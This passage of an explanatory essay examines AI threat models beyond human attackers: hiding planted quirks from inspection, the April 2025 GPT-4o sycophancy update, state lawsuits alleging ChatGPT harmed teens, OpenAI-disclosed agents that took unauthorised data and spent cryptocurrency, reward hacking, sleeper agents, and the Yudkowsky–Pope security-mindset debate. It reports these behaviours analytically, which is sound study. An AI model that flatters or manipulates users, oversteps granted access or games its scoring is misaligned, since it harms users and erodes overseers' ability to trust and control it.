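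Differences in how strongly the models showed the behaviour could explain part of that pattern. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, therefore trained groups of small models to show the same harmless quirk about equally often, but taught it to them in different ways. One quirk was mentioning submarines in military discussions. How easily four inspection methods found a quirk still depended heavily on the training. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal training often hid it better than adding it afterwards, and quirks that a model had learned by imitating another model were usually much harder to find. A real attacker could choose the training method that leaves the fewest traces. Most test models get their planted behaviour in a separate final step, so detection rates measured on them are probably too optimistic.

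## Harm without a human attacker

Jailbreaks, data extraction and backdoors all involve a person who wants a model to fail. But a model can also harm people who use it as its developers intended, and it may do damage that no user or developer asked for. A threat model that considers only human attackers leaves out the first kind of harm and describes the second poorly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

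In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for AI that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by flattering or agreeing with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

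Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, had experienced staff talk to it, and measured the reactions of a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. The automated test results were generally good, and the users liked the new model. Some of the experienced staff said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the test results and user reactions.

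The update had trained the model with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that the signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The rollout finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

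Attacking the model in tests would probably not have exposed the problem, because users didn't have to get past a safeguard. Someone who wanted encouragement to quit a job or confront a relative could get it at the first request, in an answer that no filter for dangerous content would flag. Trying the update on more users wouldn't have helped much either, because OpenAI was measuring users' approval, and the model had learned to get that approval. OpenAI needed a test for this specific harm. It has promised to add one and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release.

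OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people were harmed, so the episode is better evidence about the tests than about the harm.

### What eight states allege

In October 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, after Florida filed one in June. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

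In the lawsuits described in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), many of the alleged victims are ChatGPT's own users. The states claim that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted suicide or failed to discourage it. Arizona also claims that it encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The states cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

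Other claims do involve people with bad intentions. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. The suits also raise the problem of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) committing computer crimes against their users' wishes.

According to the complaints, some of ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to get around. By the usual definition, a suicidal teenager who persuades a chatbot to bypass its safeguards has jailbroken it, which makes the teenager the attacker. But the teenager is also the person the safeguards are supposed to protect. Closing the account would end the jailbreak but leave the teenager without help.

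OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It says users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission. It also reports that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average.

These averages don't refute the states' claims. If 99% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 1% spent five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes, and the teenagers most at risk could be in that 1%. The states still have to prove their claims in court. If their examples are true, they show that ChatGPT can contribute to terrible outcomes, but the worst cases can't show how often this happens or whether another product would have done better.

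### How many people a flaw reaches

Suppose a chatbot has two flaws. In the first, one meaningless string of 30 characters always makes the model advise people to stop taking their medicine. In the second, the model encourages 1% of the people who say they are thinking of stopping. A worst-case test of single requests scores the first flaw as 1 and the second as 0.01. But nobody types the string by accident, and someone who types it on purpose knows not to trust the answer. The string is dangerous mainly if a third party can hide it in something the model reads. The second flaw causes harm without an attacker. If a million people a week say they are thinking of stopping their medicine, the model encourages 10,000 of them.

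The expected harm from ordinary use is

$$N \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,h(x)\,],$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $h(x)$ is the harm if the model fails on request $x$, and $D$ and $p(x)$ are, as before, the distribution of requests and the chance of failure. A bad answer in ordinary use mostly harms the person who asked and perhaps a few people nearby, so the total depends on how many people get one. An attacker may need only one good answer to harm thousands of people, so a single input that works can be enough to make the model dangerous.

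A failure rate averaged over all users can also mislead. Suppose that one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users is in a fragile state of mind, and that the model gives harmful answers to 20% of these people and to nobody else. The model would harm 100,000 people a week, but they would be only 0.02% of all users, so a tester who checked 1,000 users at random would have about an 82% chance of finding no failures. A tester who simulated 20 fragile users would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. The tester has to know which groups to check, but doesn't have to search for the worst input, as a security researcher would.

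The people who use a model and the requests they make can change over time, even without an attacker. OpenAI said after the sycophancy episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. A test set made from the previous year's conversations would have contained too few requests for such advice.

Like refusal training, other safeguards can reduce ordinary harm even if attackers can get around them. ChatGPT's reminders to take a break after a long session wouldn't slow an attacker, but they may help someone who has lost track of time. Qi and colleagues point to a similar result for image classifiers, where a defence that attackers had bypassed still helped against ordinary disturbances.

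### Fine-tuning by honest customers

A customer can also damage a model's safeguards without meaning to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken its refusals. If none of the examples involves refusing, nothing in the training preserves that behavior. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 polite conversations about mortgages might therefore make it more likely to help with fraud.

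Researchers found a related effect in the later unlearning experiments, where fine-tuning on harmless texts restored hidden knowledge. They were testing what an attacker could do, but an honest customer might well fine-tune on similar texts.

A safeguard that withstood hostile retraining would probably survive the bank's fine-tuning too, so the attacker assumption is useful here. But the bank is an honest customer that wants its chatbot to be safe, so it can do something much easier, which is to repeat the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning and fix any problems. An ordinary average-case test should be enough to show whether the model has broadly stopped refusing harmful requests. Relying on the developer's published score would be a mistake, because that score describes the model before the bank changed its weights.

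### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Parts of the security standard are useful even where everyone is honest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The tasks included counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

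The questions come in families of four close variants. A lenient score gives the model credit if it succeeds at least once in several tries. A strict score gives credit for a family only if the model answers every variant correctly on every try, which means 16 correct answers if it gets four tries at each.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got 100% on the lenient score for families. They averaged 85.8% on the strict score, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Every model's lenient score was at least 7.6 percentage points higher than its strict score, and the gap reached 80.1 points for the worst model.

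If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would pass a family

$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. If all its errors were in a few families that it always got wrong, it would pass 97% of them. The actual average of about 86% lies between these, so the errors cluster in certain families but don't occur on every try. A single-try score can't distinguish these patterns. They matter to a company that uses a model for the same kind of task thousands of times, because it can avoid a task that the model always gets wrong more easily than one that it gets wrong now and then.

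The strict score resembles a worst-case test in that one failure is enough to fail a family. However, the variants represent different ways honest people might ask the same thing, and nobody searches for one that the model will get wrong. A developer could test safety the same way by asking about an overdose of a common painkiller in four wordings, four times each, and accepting the model only if all 16 answers were safe.

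Kelly and colleagues' figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose original questions that at least one of five models got wrong within four tries, and they also wanted the failures to be surprising. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a service that handles only text may be more reliable than the overall scores suggest.

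### The case for a security mindset

In everyday use, harm usually comes from a mistake by the model or a developer. Some AI researchers worry more that an advanced model could become something like an opponent, and argue that developers should approach alignment with a *security mindset*.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in a 2008 essay that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security experts think about how to make them fail. *Security Mindset*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reaction to a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He suggested painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police.

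Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic, developed the idea in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The dialogue includes a calculation much like the one for backdoor triggers. If $10^{100}$ of a program's $10^{2400}$ possible inputs make it misbehave, random testing will never find one, but an intelligent attacker might. Yudkowsky adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the search, because any process that strongly selects for a particular result can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

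The argument for applying this to AI goes roughly as follows:

1. A complex system behaves badly in some rare situations that its designers haven't thought of.
2. Ordinary use seldom reaches these situations, but a strong search can, even if nobody intends harm.
3. Developers make advanced AI by searching for weights that score well, and the AI may then search for plans that achieve its goals.
4. Good behaviour in a sample of situations is therefore weak evidence of how an advanced AI will behave.
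5. So developers should make AI safe for reasons that hold on every input, and those reasons should depend on as few assumptions as possible.

The dialogue illustrates the last step with passwords. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia" imagines a thief reading the password file, and so encrypts the file and hides the key. A better designer has the computer store only a scrambled version of each password, which it can compare with what a user types but can't easily turn back into the password. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will read the file. Yudkowsky wants the same for AI. For example, developers shouldn't rely on a guess about how fast an AI can improve itself if they can find a design that is safe at any speed.

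Yudkowsky accepts extra lines of defence, but not as a substitute for one that should hold by itself. Weak defences often fail together. If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all of them. If they all miss the same requests, one in ten gets through, and the second and third filters add nothing.

Research on image classifiers strongly supports the first two steps. The third step is the most disputed, because it relies on an analogy between making an AI and attacking one.

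Nobody can currently meet the fifth step's standard for a whole language model, but developers can apply it to parts of a system. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data resembles not storing the passwords, since the developer no longer has to assume that every attempt to extract the knowledge will fail. Agents that plan before reading untrusted text depend less on the model recognising a trick.

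People with a security mindset also take odd but harmless failures seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole, because a crash means their beliefs about the code were wrong. OpenAI might have avoided the sycophancy problem if it had treated its testers' unease the same way. But language models make odd mistakes so often that a developer that treated each one as critical could never release anything, so it would need some way to decide which to investigate.

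Yudkowsky's reliance on invented conversations and analogies has drawn criticism too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that his later book with Nate Soares offers vague theoretical arguments illustrated by parables instead of evidence. The same complaint applies to the 2017 dialogue because, although its calculation shows that rare failures can escape random testing, the number of bad inputs is made up.

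### Pope's reply

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with computer security because he thinks machine learning is too unusual a field for security intuitions to be reliable. For example, swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model often does little damage, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Researchers can also add together the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs to get a model that is good at several tasks.

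Pope's main objection is that training, unlike security, has no opponent. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will switch to the ones that work. But a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time doesn't become less effective with use, so Pope considers it very close to a full solution.

Pope accepts that some users attack models but argues that this differs from the model attacking itself, since ChatGPT doesn't steer normal conversations towards ways of breaking its own rules. He also thinks good values can't require perfect resistance to bad inputs, because people lack it. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Decent people try to stay out of such situations, and Pope expects developers can make AI do the same.

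### Training that rewards cheating

Pope is right that training doesn't plan against the developer. But it reinforces whatever scores well, which can include behavior that scores well only because the developer made a mistake. In the GPT-4o update, training probably rewarded flattery even though nobody was looking for a flaw in users' ratings.

Computer agents offer more serious examples. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its models took actions nobody had authorised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent downloaded hospital data from a government website without permission, and another spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In both cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was acceptable, then went ahead.

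The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that earlier training may have rewarded cheating. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he explains that when a scoring program doesn't detect a cheat, it rewards it, which makes the cheat more likely next time. If he is right, training can find rare flaws in a scoring program much as an attacker would, which supports the third step of the security argument. But training would not study the developer or hide its methods, so it would still be a weaker opponent than a person.

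These cases also weaken Pope's claim that the pressure to misbehave comes from users, not the model. He was describing chatbots in 2023, and agents working on long tasks have more opportunities and more reason to break rules. However, the agents seem to have been trying to finish their assigned tasks, which isn't the same as being hostile to people. The count of 19 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out.

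Pope's comparison with people has a weakness too. A person can often leave a bad situation, but a chatbot has to respond to whatever a user sends. The user can also retry as many times as necessary, and the model may remember nothing of the previous attempt. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, whereas one person's breaking point affects only that person.

His 99% figure is the share of training attempts that produce an AI with good values, not the share of situations in which a particular AI behaves well. If developers trained 50 powerful models independently and each had a 1% chance of turning out badly, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one bad model. That may be unacceptable if one bad model could cause a catastrophe. But the calculation doesn't involve an attacker, so it is a stronger reason to worry about rare catastrophes than to compare AI safety with computer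 security.

Some defenders of the security mindset reply that it never rested on a comparison with computer security. In their view, people can't specify exactly what they want, a strong search will exploit the gap, and an AI that understands what people want may still not care about it. They think these claims justify caution regardless of what happens when someone swaps a network's layers. This answers Pope's complaint about borrowed intuitions, but the claims then need their own evidence.

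Pope grants that a sufficiently catastrophic failure of alignment would create an intelligent adversary, and says that he and Yudkowsky both want to avoid creating one. Such a model could behave well in tests and badly later, as the *Sleeper Agents* models did after researchers trained them to. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. If it is very unlikely, developers should spend most of their effort on teaching good values. If it is fairly likely, they need safeguards that would still work against a model trying to defeat them. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to his dialogue, Yudkowsky treats security mindset as especially important for systems so new that their builders have no established practices to copy.

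### Misuse and misalignment

Discussions of AI risk usually distinguish *misuse*, in which people use AI to do harm, from *misalignment*, in which an AI does harm without anyone intending it. Richard Ngo suggests in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that researchers should perhaps drop the distinction.

Ngo starts from the spread of agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent gives it a harmful goal and lets it work alone. An agent that has developed a harmful goal by itself might take all the same steps. The two cases differ only in where the goal came from, and Ngo doubts that this is the most important part.

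The technical problems are similar as well. A model that misbehaves only under certain conditions is hard to detect, whether an attacker planted the behaviour or it arose in training. A message from one AI that makes another misbehave is much like a jailbreak by a person.

Ngo also argues that who is involved matters more for policy than whether the case counts as misuse. He thinks states have built or would build most of the worst bioweapons, though people often discuss bioweapons as a terrorist threat. The risk that terrorists might build them with an openly available model is a reason to restrict such models. But states will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and open models might help other people defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single private server is a very different problem from one that a major military has adopted.

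He proposes thinking instead about *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AIs that try to take power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know whether the people or the AIs are in charge, and he thinks they usually don't need to. He also hopes to prevent a political split between people who fear small groups, and so worry about AI spreading too widely, and people who worry about AI giving large organisations too much control.

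Ngo makes a good case for sharing research, since a defence against an agent that is attacking a computer network should work regardless of where the agent's goal came from. But the right fix afterwards depends on the source of the goal. If a criminal gave the order, the company can close the account and the police can look for the criminal. If the goal came from training, every copy of the model may have it, so closing one account would do almost nothing.

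His definition also covers only attempts to take power. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user's delusions doesn't belong to a misaligned coalition, and neither does a bank that accidentally weakens a model's refusals. Researchers who organised their work around such coalitions would still need a separate way to find and count these harms.
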